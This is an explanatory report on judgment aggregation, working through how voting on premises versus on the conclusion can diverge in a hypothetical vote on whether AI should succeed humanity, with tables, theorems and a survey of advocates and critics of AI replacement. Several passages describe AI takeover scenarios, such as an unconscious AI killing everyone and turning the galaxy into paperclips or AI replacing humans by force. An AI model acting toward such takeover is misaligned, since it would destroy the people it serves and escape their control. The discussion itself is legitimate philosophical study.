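# Voting on the premises or on the conclusion: how a majority should decide whether AI succeeds humanity

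## The two ways of voting and why they can disagree

AI succession here means that AI systems take humanity's place and humans go extinct. A group could vote on whether this should happen in two ways. It could ask its members directly whether AI should succeed humanity and count the answers. Or it could have them vote on each of the questions on which the answer depends, such as whether the AI would be conscious, and derive the answer from those results. Both methods use majority voting, yet the same people with the same opinions can reach a yes by one and a no by the other. Judgment aggregation, a field that draws on law, philosophy, economics and computer science, studies how this happens and what a group can do about it.

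Three voters might agree that AI should succeed humanity if the AI would be conscious, it would flourish, and human extinction would not be bad, and that otherwise it should not. Voter 1 thinks the AI would not be conscious, but that it would flourish in the sense of achieving its aims, and that human extinction would not be bad. Voter 2 thinks the AI would be conscious and human extinction would not be bad, but that the AI would not flourish because its future would go badly for it. Voter 3 thinks the AI would be conscious and would flourish, but that human extinction would be bad.

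| | The AI would be conscious | It would flourish | Human extinction would not be bad | AI should succeed humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Voter 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (0–3) |

If the chairperson takes a show of hands on each of the first three statements, all of them pass by two to one, and the chairperson announces that AI should succeed humanity. But nobody in the room supports that result, so when the chairperson hands out ballots with only the last question on them, all three people vote no.

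The three statements are the *premises*, and the statement that AI should succeed humanity is the *conclusion*. The group agrees on a *connection rule*, which specifies which combinations of answers to the premises make the conclusion true. The rule in the example, called the *standard rule* from here on, is that succession should happen if and only if the AI would be conscious, it would flourish, and human extinction would not be bad. The next section compares it with other rules. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the group takes a majority vote on each premise, and the connection rule then determines the conclusion. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, voters weigh the premises privately and vote only on the conclusion. *Divergence* occurs when the two procedures give opposite answers from the same opinions.

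Published work on how the two ways of voting can disagree deals with courts, committees and workplaces, and none of it seems to address AI succession. The general theory below comes from the works cited with it, but the succession examples and their arithmetic are original to this report.

The two ways of voting disagree in the table because a different majority accepts each premise. Voters 2 and 3 accept the premise about consciousness, Voters 1 and 3 the one about flourishing, and Voters 1 and 2 the one about extinction, so no voter accepts all three. As Pettit (2001) explains in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, rules that require every premise produce this conflict when each premise has majority support but only a minority accepts them all. The size of the group makes no difference. Dietrich (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma*, describes a similar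 conflict in a population split into three equal camps. If each voter in the succession table represents a third of the world's adults, each premise gets 67% of the vote and succession gets none.

Under the standard rule, the two procedures also disagree only when the premise-based vote approves succession and the conclusion-based vote rejects it. If any premise fails to get a majority, the people who accept all three premises cannot be a majority either, so both procedures reject succession.

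### From courts to any group that gives reasons

The problem came out of American legal scholarship. Theories of adjudication had treated judging as the work of one person, although appeal courts almost always sit as panels. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, asked what changes when several judges decide together, and found that a court can lack a virtue that all its judges have. The court will avoid contradicting itself from case to case if each judge does, but judges who each hold a coherent view of the law may still produce an incoherent body of decisions, because they may differ over what coherence requires.

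The voting paradox itself came after that article. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, traces its first appearance to a paper that Kornhauser published alone in 1992. It became central only in Kornhauser and Sager (1993), *The One and the Many*, an article on appeals that depend on two or more issues. Many accounts trace the paradox to the earlier article instead, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, which also lists forerunners as early as the mathematician Poisson in 1837.

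The disagreement became famous through the example of a claim for breach of contract before three judges. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach. Another finds conduct that would be a breach, but no valid contract. The third finds both. So two of the three judges find a valid contract, two find a breach, and only one finds the defendant liable. The plaintiff wins if the court votes issue by issue but loses if it votes on the case as a whole. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) set out the case again in *The Many as One* and entered the court's view of liability as "Y / N".

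Both methods are defensible. As Mongin explains, a vote on the whole case respects each judge's deliberation, including the decision the judge would have made alone. A vote on the issues ensures that the court's decision, like each judge's own, rests on the kind of reasons the law allows. Ideally a court would have both advantages, but in the contract case it cannot.

Pettit, a political philosopher, extended the problem beyond the courts. Any group that judges on the basis of reasons can face it, whether or not legal doctrine sets those reasons, so he replaced the word "doctrinal" with "discursive". He also preferred "dilemma" to "paradox", since the group faces a hard choice, not a paradox in the strict sense. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give a workplace case with the same pattern as the succession table. Three employees who own their company must decide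 whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each employee denies a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two to one, but all three vote against giving up the pay rise.

Pettit's list of groups that face the dilemma runs from review panels to political society as a whole, and Mongin calls the last of these the only problematic one. His doubt matters here because a vote on succession would presumably go to an electorate far larger than any court. The arithmetic is the same for a group of any size, but it is less clear that an electorate of strangers needs consistent reasons, as a court does. A later section covers Pettit's argument that it does.

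Mongin also insists that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are different problems. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of reaching a conclusion, while the discursive dilemma is a contradiction within a single set of judgments. We can see the dilemma in the succession example by adding a column to the table for the standard rule, which all three voters accept. A majority then accepts five statements: the AI would be conscious, it would flourish, human extinction would not be bad, the standard rule holds, and AI should not succeed humanity. These cannot all be true, and we can see that without knowing which are premises and which is the conclusion.

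This formulation made a general mathematical theory possible, because the theory can treat all propositions alike. Mongin thinks it also lost something. Judges vote on findings about the case, not on the law of contract, which determines what those findings imply and may be closer to a command than to a proposition. The comparison fits succession less well, since no statute sets the standard rule and voters could reasonably dispute it. Still, whoever designs the vote has to choose a procedure, so the relevant problem is the clash between the two methods. From here on, "divergence" means that clash.

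### The List and Pettit theorem

One might hope that the fault lies with simple majority voting and that a cleverer rule would avoid the contradiction. List and Pettit proved that, within certain limits, no rule does. Their theorem covers every procedure that takes the yes-or-no judgments of a group's members and returns yes-or-no judgments for the group. They ask three things of such a procedure:

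- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for any combination of opinions the members might have, provided that each member's own opinions are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which opinion. If two members swap all their judgments, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The procedure treats all propositions alike. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and the same pattern of support leads to the same result whatever the proposition is about.

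They also require the group's judgments to be rational in the way that each member's are: complete (the group accepts either each proposition at issue or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts every proposition at issue that follows from those it already accepts). The theorem is that no procedure meets all these demands once a group of two or more people has to judge two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negation of that conjunction.

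List and Pettit give the formal proof in an appendix, but the three-judge case takes only a few lines. Together, anonymity and systematicity mean that the court's judgment on a proposition depends only on how many judges support it, and in the same way for every proposition. When the judges split two to one, completeness and consistency require that exactly one side wins. Suppose the side with two votes wins. Then the court accepts that there was a valid contract and that there was a breach, but also that the defendant is not liable, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that the side with one vote wins. Then the court holds the defendant liable because one judge does, and denies that there was a valid contract because another judge does, which is also a contradiction. Adding a third premise doesn't remove the conflict if all three judges accept it and the court accepts whatever all its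 judges accept.

Raising the threshold for acceptance lets the group avoid contradiction only by leaving some questions undecided. If the three voters on succession required unanimity for every proposition, they would reject succession without contradicting themselves, but they would have no collective view on consciousness, flourishing or extinction, because they are not unanimous on any of them.

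Both procedures in the opening example are compatible with the theorem because each gives up one of its conditions. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, since it counts votes on the premises and ignores votes on the conclusion. The conclusion-based procedure in its simplest form gives up completeness, since, as Dietrich notes, the group either forms no judgment on the premises or adopts judgments that fit its verdict. The second option means overruling a majority on some premise, which List and Pettit also count as legitimate. The three voters might keep their unanimous no and conclude that the group was wrong about at least one premise. A group could also give one person authority to resolve conflicts, which gives up anonymity, or rely on its members' opinions being similar enough that no conflict arises, which gives up universal domain. A group still has to choose a procedure,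 because no neutral voting rule keeps every majority and never contradicts itself, but the theorem doesn't show which one to use.

Later theorems weakened systematicity, the most disputable condition. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, remarks that it has little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it. Researchers therefore turned to *independence*, which requires only that the group's view of a proposition depend on the members' views of that same proposition. (This is unrelated to the statistical independence that the jury theorem needs.) Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that for sufficiently connected questions, such as those before the court, dictatorship is the only rational procedure that respects independence and unanimous opinions for every possible set of judgments. In a dictatorship, the group adopts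 the judgments of one fixed member.

Asking for numbers instead of yes or no would not help either. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the impossibility to quantities. In its example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the two. The median estimates are 106 thousand euros and 26 million workers, which multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. The averages do not match either. A poll on succession that asked for probabilities would have the same problem. Suppose one voter gives a 90% chance that the AI would be conscious and a 10% chance that it would flourish, another gives the reverse, and both treat the two questions as unrelated. Each then puts the chance of a conscious and flourishing AI at 9%, but the group's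 average answers to the two questions are 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%.

### What it means for a vote to be correct

A group can be consistent and still be wrong. Before asking which procedure is right more often, we have to say what being right means, which requires the distinction Kornhauser and Sager drew between preferences and judgments in their 1986 article. A parent who asks three children whether they would rather see a film or play miniature golf is collecting preferences. The children can't be mistaken in the relevant sense, so a good procedure is one that reflects what they want. When the organisers of a horse race ask three stewards whether one jockey improperly cut off another, they are collecting judgments. They use the stewards' opinions to find out what happened, so a good procedure is one that tends to reach the correct answer.

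Whether an AI would be conscious is a question for stewards. There is presumably a fact of the matter, even if it is hard to find, so two people who disagree about it cannot both be right. Whether human extinction would be bad is harder to classify, because some philosophers hold that value judgments are preferences. Kornhauser and Sager find this view odd because someone who thinks every human life is valuable and someone who values only her own life each think the other is mistaken, and people don't treat differences of taste that way. They add that correctness in their sense doesn't require a deep theory of truth, since it can rest on shared criteria for settling disputes, as the score of a basketball game does.

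That last point is of limited help with extinction, where shared criteria are missing. If the third premise is a matter of preference, no vote on it is correct or incorrect, and neither is a vote on succession that depends on it. A reader who holds this view can still compare the two procedures for fairness. The results on accuracy, here and later, assume that each premise has a right answer. Under the standard rule, those answers determine the right answer on succession, and a vote on succession is correct when it matches that answer.

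The basic result about accuracy is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a majority vote on a single yes-or-no question with a right answer. In its simplest version, all voters have the same *competence*, the probability that a voter judges a given premise correctly, and this probability is greater than one half. The theorem also assumes *independence* between voters, which means that, given the facts, whether one voter is correct does not affect the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as the number grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

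Kornhauser and Sager picture a bag of white and blue marbles, in which white stands for a correct judgment. Each voter draws one marble and puts it back. If more than half the marbles in the bag are white, drawing more marbles makes it more likely that most of those drawn are white. If each voter is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. For *p* = 0.6, this is 0.648, slightly better than a single voter's 0.6. With 101 such voters, it is about 0.98.

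By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If voters are right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right with probability 0.352 and one among 101 with probability of about 0.02, so a large vote on a question that most people get wrong is almost sure to give the wrong answer. Nobody has a record of past cases that shows how often people correctly judge whether an AI is conscious, so the assumption about competence is a gamble for that premise.

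Kornhauser and Sager report versions of the theorem that allow voters to differ in competence, provided that the average is above one half. But Dietrich and List, who prove a version for any number of connected questions, call their own assumptions very unrealistic. In a vote on succession, independence is the assumption more likely to fail. Millions of voters who formed their view of machine consciousness from the same few articles and films would tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes would carry much less information than the same number of independent votes. Discussion before the vote also makes voters' errors correlated. Kornhauser and Sager still think deliberation helps on balance, because overlooking a good argument is usually a greater danger than hearing a bad one, though they admit they have not shown this.

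When people vote on three premises, Condorcet's theorem leaves open whether one voter's answers to different premises are independent of each other. A voter who judges correctly whether the AI would be conscious may or may not be more likely than others to judge correctly whether it would flourish. This kind of independence can hold without independence between voters, and vice versa. Pettit and Rabinowicz (2001), in *Appendix*, a short supplement to Pettit's article, combined the jury theorem with the discursive dilemma. Both kinds of independence need to be stated in the later work on how reliable each procedure is.

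## Choosing the premises and the rule that connects them

Before anyone can vote on the premises, someone has to write them down. According to Cariani (2013), in *Aggregating with Reason(s)*, the standard model requires that the premises neither imply nor exclude one another, and that every combination of answers to them settles the conclusion. The group must also agree beforehand which propositions count as reasons and which proposition they support. Cariani thinks these requirements limit the model to rather artificial cases. The opening example was stipulated to meet them, but the positions people actually take on succession don't fit them so neatly.

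### Who wants AI to succeed humanity

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can design artificial creatures who live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should arrange its own extinction so that the resources go to them. He starts from the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to benefit ourselves when future generations lose far more than we gain, even if our choice also changes who will be born. In that case no particular future person ends up worse off than they would have been, so the wrong must be that we chose a future with less wellbeing over one with more. Shiller sees no good way to accept this and deny that we should choose the better future when we would give up comparatively little, and he thinks a future of artificial creatures would be better.

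His proposal excludes force and suicide. Each generation would be smaller than the last, or people would have artificial children instead of natural ones. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do as a species, but not that anyone has a duty to take part.

Other advocates give other reasons. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium in New York organised by the AI market researcher Dan Faggella. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it further. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, appeals to the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. A researcher from a large AI company said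 he would accept the end of humanity because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI systems, which learn from human text.

Many people who expect AI to transform the world don't want succession in this sense. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes advocates of AI systems that would displace us from people who want humans to become something else by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres opposes both groups and expects biological humans to die out either way, because more capable beings would have no use for them and would want their resources. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions but suggests humans could keep the resources near them, so humanity would lose power without dying out.

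The ballot therefore has to define extinction. Some writers on the long-term future count any descendants of comparable moral standing, even digital ones, as human. A voter who uses "human" that way could welcome the replacement of our species and still deny that humanity had gone extinct.

### What a yes to each premise asserts

Someone who votes yes on the first premise asserts that the AI would have experiences, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that AI. This is partly a metaphysical claim that a machine could be conscious and partly a prediction that the AI that replaced us would be. Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible and admits that this may be his most controversial assumption. He argues for it briefly, starting from the growing success of artificial neurons in doing what biological ones do. He reasons that if we can build creatures that act as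 we do because of similar cognitive processes, we should think they have similar experiences, as we already do with animals.

Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, is more worried about which AI we would get. He suggests that anything clever enough to outcompete humans might be conscious, but that it's also possible only a tiny subset of useful ways of processing information produces consciousness. In his pessimistic scenario, an AI that feels nothing kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He and Shiller could agree on every fact and still answer the first question differently if one is thinking of an AI designed to be conscious and the other of whichever AI prevails. Other voters may be unable to honestly answer yes or no because they think we could never know whether a machine was conscious. Shiller calls this doubt very reasonable.

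Deciding whether the AI would flourish takes a prediction about what its life would be like and a judgment about what makes a life good. Shiller is optimistic on both counts. He argues that evolution shaped humans to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly, and that designers need not copy any of this. Some object that obstacles give life meaning, and he replies that designers could include whichever obstacles do the most good.

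But Shiller's thesis is that the AI would live significantly better lives than humans do, while the premise is only that it would flourish. A voter could accept that premise while thinking the AI's life would be barely worth living. The difference matters on some views about the value of populations. As Bentham's Bulldog explains, on *totalism* only the total amount of wellbeing counts, while on *critical-level* theories an extra happy life is good only if it is happy enough. A galaxy full of mildly contented AI systems might be close to ideal on totalism but bad on a critical-level theory. Asking voters whether the AI would live significantly better lives than humans do would at least test the claim that Shiller's argument depends on.

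The word "flourish" may not cover several of Alexander's conditions for accepting AI successors. He would like them to be distinct individuals, not a hive mind, and to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI might develop some of these traits whatever its goal, since even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to make better paperclip machines. It might not develop music, which seems to be a by-product of how human brains work, and it could presumably be conscious and content without it. The organiser can leave such conditions inside "flourish", where voters will interpret them differently, or ask about each one separately. Under a rule that requires every premise, each added question is another condition that succession has to meet, so the organiser can influence the result by choosing how to split the questions.

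The third premise is a value judgment. The main positions on it differ over whether to object to the process of dying out, the absence of humans afterwards, or both. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely stopped having children. On a *further-loss view*, the absence of humans is also bad, because it means no more happy lives, no more art and no chance to finish what earlier generations began. On a *pro-extinctionist view*, the absence of humans would be an improvement, for instance because human life contains so much suffering. Most people who hold this view still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

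| | The AI kills everyone | People freely stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss view | Bad | Bad, unless the AI makes up for the loss |
| Pro-extinctionist view | A terrible process with a better state at the end | Not bad |

Under two of the three positions, the answer depends on how humanity would die out, so the ballot has to describe this. Otherwise, a voter picturing a massacre and a voter picturing a falling birth rate will appear to disagree about values, even though they may share them.

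Shiller accepts the third premise if the extinction is gradual and voluntary. He finds it convincing that an earlier end to humanity is not bad in itself, especially if something better replaces us, and he regards our attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. The reporter for Vox answers that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point. Things have value to someone, and humans have value to humans. Other opponents compare humanity to family. They prefer humanity to other minds, just as they prefer their own relatives to strangers with similar traits. These opponents reject the third premise if "bad" on the ballot means bad from the voters' standpoint, but if it means bad from an impartial standpoint, some of them could accept the premise and still oppose succession.

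### When one premise contains another

Voter 1 in the opening example thought the AI would not be conscious but would flourish, in the sense of achieving its aims. Many people would call that a contradiction, because they think nothing can go well or badly for something that feels nothing. If they are right, everyone who thinks the AI would flourish must also think it would be conscious, so a majority for flourishing guarantees a majority for consciousness. The group could then drop the consciousness question without changing the result.

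The link also rules out the opening result, in which voting on the premises produces a yes that every voter opposes. If flourishing requires consciousness, only two premises affect the outcome. When each has a majority, at least one voter accepts both, because any two majorities of the same group overlap. That voter accepts every premise and so votes for succession. The two procedures can still give opposite answers.

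A link of this kind causes no other problem. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, show that with an odd number of voters, the majority results on the premises are consistent as long as every conflict among the premises comes down to a clash between two of them. "It would flourish" and "it would not be conscious" clash in this way, and majorities can't accept both, because at least one voter would have to accept both. Conflicts that require three statements can make the majority results inconsistent. Suppose a ballot includes "the AI would be conscious", "if the AI were conscious, it would suffer" and "the AI would not suffer". Any two of these are compatible, but all three are not. If each of three voters rejects a different statement and accepts the other two, every statement passes by two votes to one, and the group contradicts itself before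 reaching the conclusion.

The usual way to fix a redundant premise is to make it a conditional question, such as "If the AI were conscious, would it flourish?" A voter who thinks the AI would feel nothing can then answer either yes or no. But in elementary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. On that reading, everyone who denied that the AI would be conscious would count as a yes. Dietrich and Mongin point out that other kinds of conditional avoid this problem, and the question above is naturally read as one of them.

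The repair can change the outcome. In this example, all three voters follow the standard rule and agree that human extinction would not be bad and that flourishing requires consciousness.

| | The AI would be conscious | It would flourish | It would flourish if it were conscious | AI should succeed humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Voter 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
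| Majority | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) |

If the premise is worded as "the AI would flourish", it fails, and succession loses under both procedures. If it is worded as "the AI would flourish if it were conscious", every premise passes, so succession wins under the premise-based procedure but still loses the direct vote. The voters' views are the same in both versions, but Voter 1's doubt about consciousness counts against two premises in the first and only one in the second.

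People disagree about whether flourishing requires consciousness. It does if wellbeing consists in pleasant experiences, but if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, or in knowledge and achievement, an AI with aims might do well without feeling anything. On the second view, Voter 1's original answers were coherent and the original question didn't need changing, though someone who holds that view may wonder why the standard rule requires consciousness at all. The conditional wording lets people on both sides answer without first settling what wellbeing is.

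The extinction question is harder to separate from the others. Someone who objects to extinction only because it would leave the universe without happy lives will drop the objection if a flourishing AI would provide them. If the organiser asks whether extinction would be bad given everything that followed, her answer will already include her views on consciousness and flourishing, and the vote on the third premise will be close to a vote on succession itself. The organiser can avoid this by asking whether the loss of humanity would be bad in itself, but then a voter can answer yes and still think the loss worth accepting, which the standard rule does not allow.

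### A rule with "or" in it

The standard rule is strict because only one of the eight possible combinations of answers to its three yes-or-no premises favours succession. Several of the views above fit the looser *mixed rule* better. Under this rule, succession is permissible if human extinction would not be bad, or if the AI would be conscious and flourish. Somebody with an equivalence view can accept it because they think that what comes after extinction makes no difference if nobody suffers or dies early. Somebody with a further-loss view can accept it if a conscious and flourishing AI would make up for what was lost.

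Five of the eight combinations satisfy the mixed rule. They include the case in which extinction would not be bad and the AI would feel nothing, so the rule would let Alexander's paperclip maximiser take over the galaxy if humanity had first died out in an acceptable way. The mixed rule also supports a weaker conclusion. People may be permitted to do something they have no reason to do, so a ballot under this rule should ask whether AI may succeed humanity, not whether it should.

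The two rules also differ under majority voting. Under both, the premises can pass while the direct vote on the conclusion fails, but only the mixed rule allows the reverse. Both tables below use the conditional version of the flourishing question.

| | The AI would be conscious | It would flourish if it were conscious | Human extinction would not be bad | AI may succeed humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
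| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (0–3) | No (1–2) |

Here the group finds that the AI would be conscious and would flourish, so the premise-based procedure permits succession, even though two of the three voters think succession is impermissible.

| | The AI would be conscious | It would flourish if it were conscious | Human extinction would not be bad | AI may succeed humanity |
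|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | No | No | No |
| Majority | No (1–2) | No (1–2) | No (1–2) | Yes (2–1) |

Now no premise wins a majority, so the premise-based procedure forbids succession, even though two of the three voters would permit it, each for a different reason.

In a larger group, voting on the premises can contradict a nearly unanimous direct vote. Suppose 50 of 101 voters accept only the premise that extinction would not be bad, 50 accept only the other two premises, and one accepts none of the three. Each premise fails with 50 votes, but succession wins the direct vote by 100 to 1. Voting on the premises can also approve succession when almost everyone rejects it. If all 101 voters think extinction would be bad, 50 accept only the consciousness premise, 50 accept only the flourishing premise, and one accepts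 both, then those two premises pass with 51 votes each, but the direct vote is 100 to 1 against succession.

When any one of several premises would be enough to establish a conclusion, a premise-based vote can reject that conclusion even if everyone accepts it. Cariani gives an example, first identified by Nehring, in which three judges each accept a different one of three such premises. All three judges accept the conclusion, but every premise fails by two to one, so the premise-based procedure declares the conclusion false. The same could happen to advocates of succession. One might favour it because AI would spread consciousness, another because AI would be more intelligent, and a third because something of the human spirit would survive in it. If each thought the other two reasons mistaken, a premise-based vote among them would reject succession even though all three favoured it.

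Whether such an agreement deserves respect may depend on how the voters reached it. In one of Cariani's cases, an investor puts equal sums into two companies. One stockbroker expects the first company to rise by 10% and the second to stay level, and another expects the reverse. Both predict that the portfolio will rise by 5%, but each prediction rests on a forecast that the other stockbroker rejects, so their agreement is not very reassuring. In another case, two people in a park see a distant figure and judge from its size and speed that it is a child. One then decides that it is a boy and the other that it is a girl. They based the shared judgment on other evidence, so this disagreement hardly weakens it. The voting record has the same pattern in both cases, so a rule that uses only yes-or-no answers cannot treat them differently.

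### When voters reject the rule

So far every voter has followed the organiser's rule, but many real voters would not. Three people might all think that the AI would be conscious and would flourish, and that human extinction would be bad but the gain would outweigh the loss. All three would vote for succession, yet under the standard rule the premise-based procedure would reject it because the third premise would get no votes. Shiller's argument could lead voters to this position, since it weighs a great benefit to future generations against a smaller loss to ourselves. Someone could accept it and still think that extinction would be bad.

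Other voters would reject succession even if they accepted all three premises. They might feel about humanity as a father feels about his children. He would not exchange them for cleverer and kinder ones, even if he did not think his own were worth more from a neutral standpoint. Alexander raises a different objection. He imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth. They are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than we are, but he thinks we should stop them if we can because we have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not replace us by force.

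If three such voters answer yes to every premise, the premise-based procedure approves succession even though all of them oppose it. Unlike the conflict in the opening example, which needed voters who disagreed with one another, this one would arise with only one voter. A better way of combining votes would not help, because the organiser is drawing a conclusion from the voters' answers that they don't draw themselves.

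Adding the missing consideration to the ballot works for Alexander's objection, since "the replacement would happen without force" is a good fourth premise. It works less well for the other objections. For voters who weigh gains against losses, the third premise would have to say that the gain would outweigh the loss of humanity, and nobody can judge that without a view on whether the AI would flourish. For voters who put their own kind first, the ballot would need a premise such as "our preference for our own kind is not a good enough reason to refuse", which for them is more or less the same question as whether AI should succeed humanity.

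An organiser can look for the problem by asking about the premises and the conclusion on the same ballot. Under the standard rule, a majority for succession alongside a failed premise proves that some voters are not following the rule, because nobody who follows it can support succession while rejecting a premise. An individual ballot can also show that a voter is not following the rule, but it doesn't always. Someone who would refuse succession on any terms, and who also thinks the AI would feel nothing, answers no to the first premise and no to succession, just as a follower of the standard rule would. Dietrich and Mongin make a related point about contract law, which they think specifies what the defendant would owe if certain things were true, not merely which findings go together. So the organiser should ask about the rule directly: if the AI were conscious and flourishing, and human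 extinction were not bad, should AI succeed humanity?

Even that question assumes that people reason from the premises to the conclusion. Cariani argues that they often don't, and that two people with identical opinions may hold them for opposite reasons. Shiller expects some readers to treat his argument as a *reductio*, rejecting one of its assumptions because they find the conclusion unacceptable. A voter who decides that machines can't be conscious because otherwise we might have to make way for them is reasoning from the conclusion to the premise. His vote on consciousness mostly reflects his attitude to succession, so the group learns little from it about whether machines can be conscious.

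Miller (2008), in *Judgment Aggregation and Subjective Decision-Making*, found that the discursive dilemma persists even when voters can each decide how the premises bear on the conclusion. In Miller's model, only a type of unanimity rule can guarantee a group decision that is consistent with supporting reasons, and only for a small class of ways of reasoning.

The group could instead vote on the rule, which Dietrich and Mongin allow to be one of the premises. It should do this explicitly and before the count. If the organiser infers the group's rule from the majorities on the premises and the conclusion, the result can be absurd. In the contract case, the court would reject the legal doctrine that all three of its judges accept, and in the opening vote on succession, the group would likewise reject the standard rule.

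A majority may also fail to agree on any rule. If one voter holds the standard rule, another holds the mixed rule and a third opposes succession on any terms, each position loses two to one. Without an agreed rule, the group can't draw a conclusion from its answers to the premises. It can decide only by voting on succession itself, with each member applying a different rule.

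## Estimating whether the two results will diverge

If a group agrees on the standard rule and all its members follow it, the organiser can often predict before either vote whether the two procedures will give the same result. The prediction depends on how many people accept each premise and how many accept all three.

### Why divergence runs one way

Under the standard rule, everyone who votes for succession accepts every premise. So if a majority votes for succession, a majority also accepts each premise, and the premise-based procedure approves succession too. The two results can therefore diverge only when the premise-based procedure approves succession and the conclusion-based procedure rejects it, as in the opening example.

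An organiser who has held only one of the votes can sometimes use this result to infer the outcome of the other. If a premise fails, succession would have lost the direct vote too. If succession wins the direct vote, every premise would have passed. The organiser can't infer the other outcome when all three premises pass, or when succession loses the direct vote.

The proof assumes that both procedures use the same *quota*, the share of votes a proposition needs to pass. Suppose the group requires two-thirds for each premise but only a simple majority for succession. If 60% of voters accept all three premises and the rest accept none, succession passes in the direct vote even though every premise fails.

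The direction of divergence also depends on the connection rule. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, considers a rule under which either of two premises establishes the conclusion. A voter who rejects the conclusion must then reject both premises, so a majority against the conclusion is also a majority against each premise. Under this rule, the premise-based procedure can reject what the conclusion-based procedure approves, but not the reverse. The mixed rule contains both an "and" and an "or", so it allows divergence in both directions.

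### What the results on the premises imply

Suppose the organiser knows that shares *a*, *b* and *c* of voters accept the first, second and third premises, but not which voters they are. Support for succession cannot exceed the smallest share, because everyone who supports succession accepts that premise. It cannot fall below *a* + *b* + *c* − 2, or below zero if that number is negative. A share 1 − *a* of voters rejects the first premise, 1 − *b* the second and 1 − *c* the third. Together these groups make up at most 3 − (*a* + *b* + *c*) of the voters, which happens when they don't overlap, and everyone else accepts all three premises. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

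If 60% of voters think the AI would be conscious, 65% think it would flourish and 55% think human extinction would not be bad, every premise passes and the premise-based procedure approves succession. Support for succession could still be anywhere from 0% to 55%. Among 100 voters, 40 reject the first premise, 35 the second and 45 the third. Those 120 rejections are enough for every voter to reject at least one premise, in which case nobody supports succession. At the other extreme, the 55 voters who accept the third premise also accept the other two, and succession wins. If the answers are independent, support is 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.55, or about 21%.

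Support for the three premises guarantees a majority for succession only if the three percentages add up to more than 250%. If each premise has 84% support, the total is 252%, so at least 52% of voters accept all three. If each has 83%, the total is 249%, and support for succession could be as low as 49%. If voters' answers to the three premises are unrelated, 80% support for each is enough to give succession about 51%.

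The more premises there are, the higher their average support must be to guarantee a majority for the conclusion. It must exceed 75% with two premises, 83% with three and 90% with five. Splitting "flourish" into separate questions about happiness, individuality and art therefore makes it harder for an organiser to be sure that a majority supports succession when majorities accept every premise.

### How likely divergence is

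List calculated how often the two results would diverge if each voter's opinions were partly a matter of chance. In his main model, the conclusion requires two premises, and a voter can accept both, only the first, only the second, or neither. List assigns a probability to each pattern, uses the same probabilities for every voter, and assumes that voters form their opinions independently. The table gives some of his results.

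| Accept both | First only | Second only | Neither | Divergence, 3 voters | Divergence, 101 voters | Divergence, 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 34% | 54% |
| 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 11% | 71% | Over 99% |
| 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 58% | 74% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12% | 42% | 26% |
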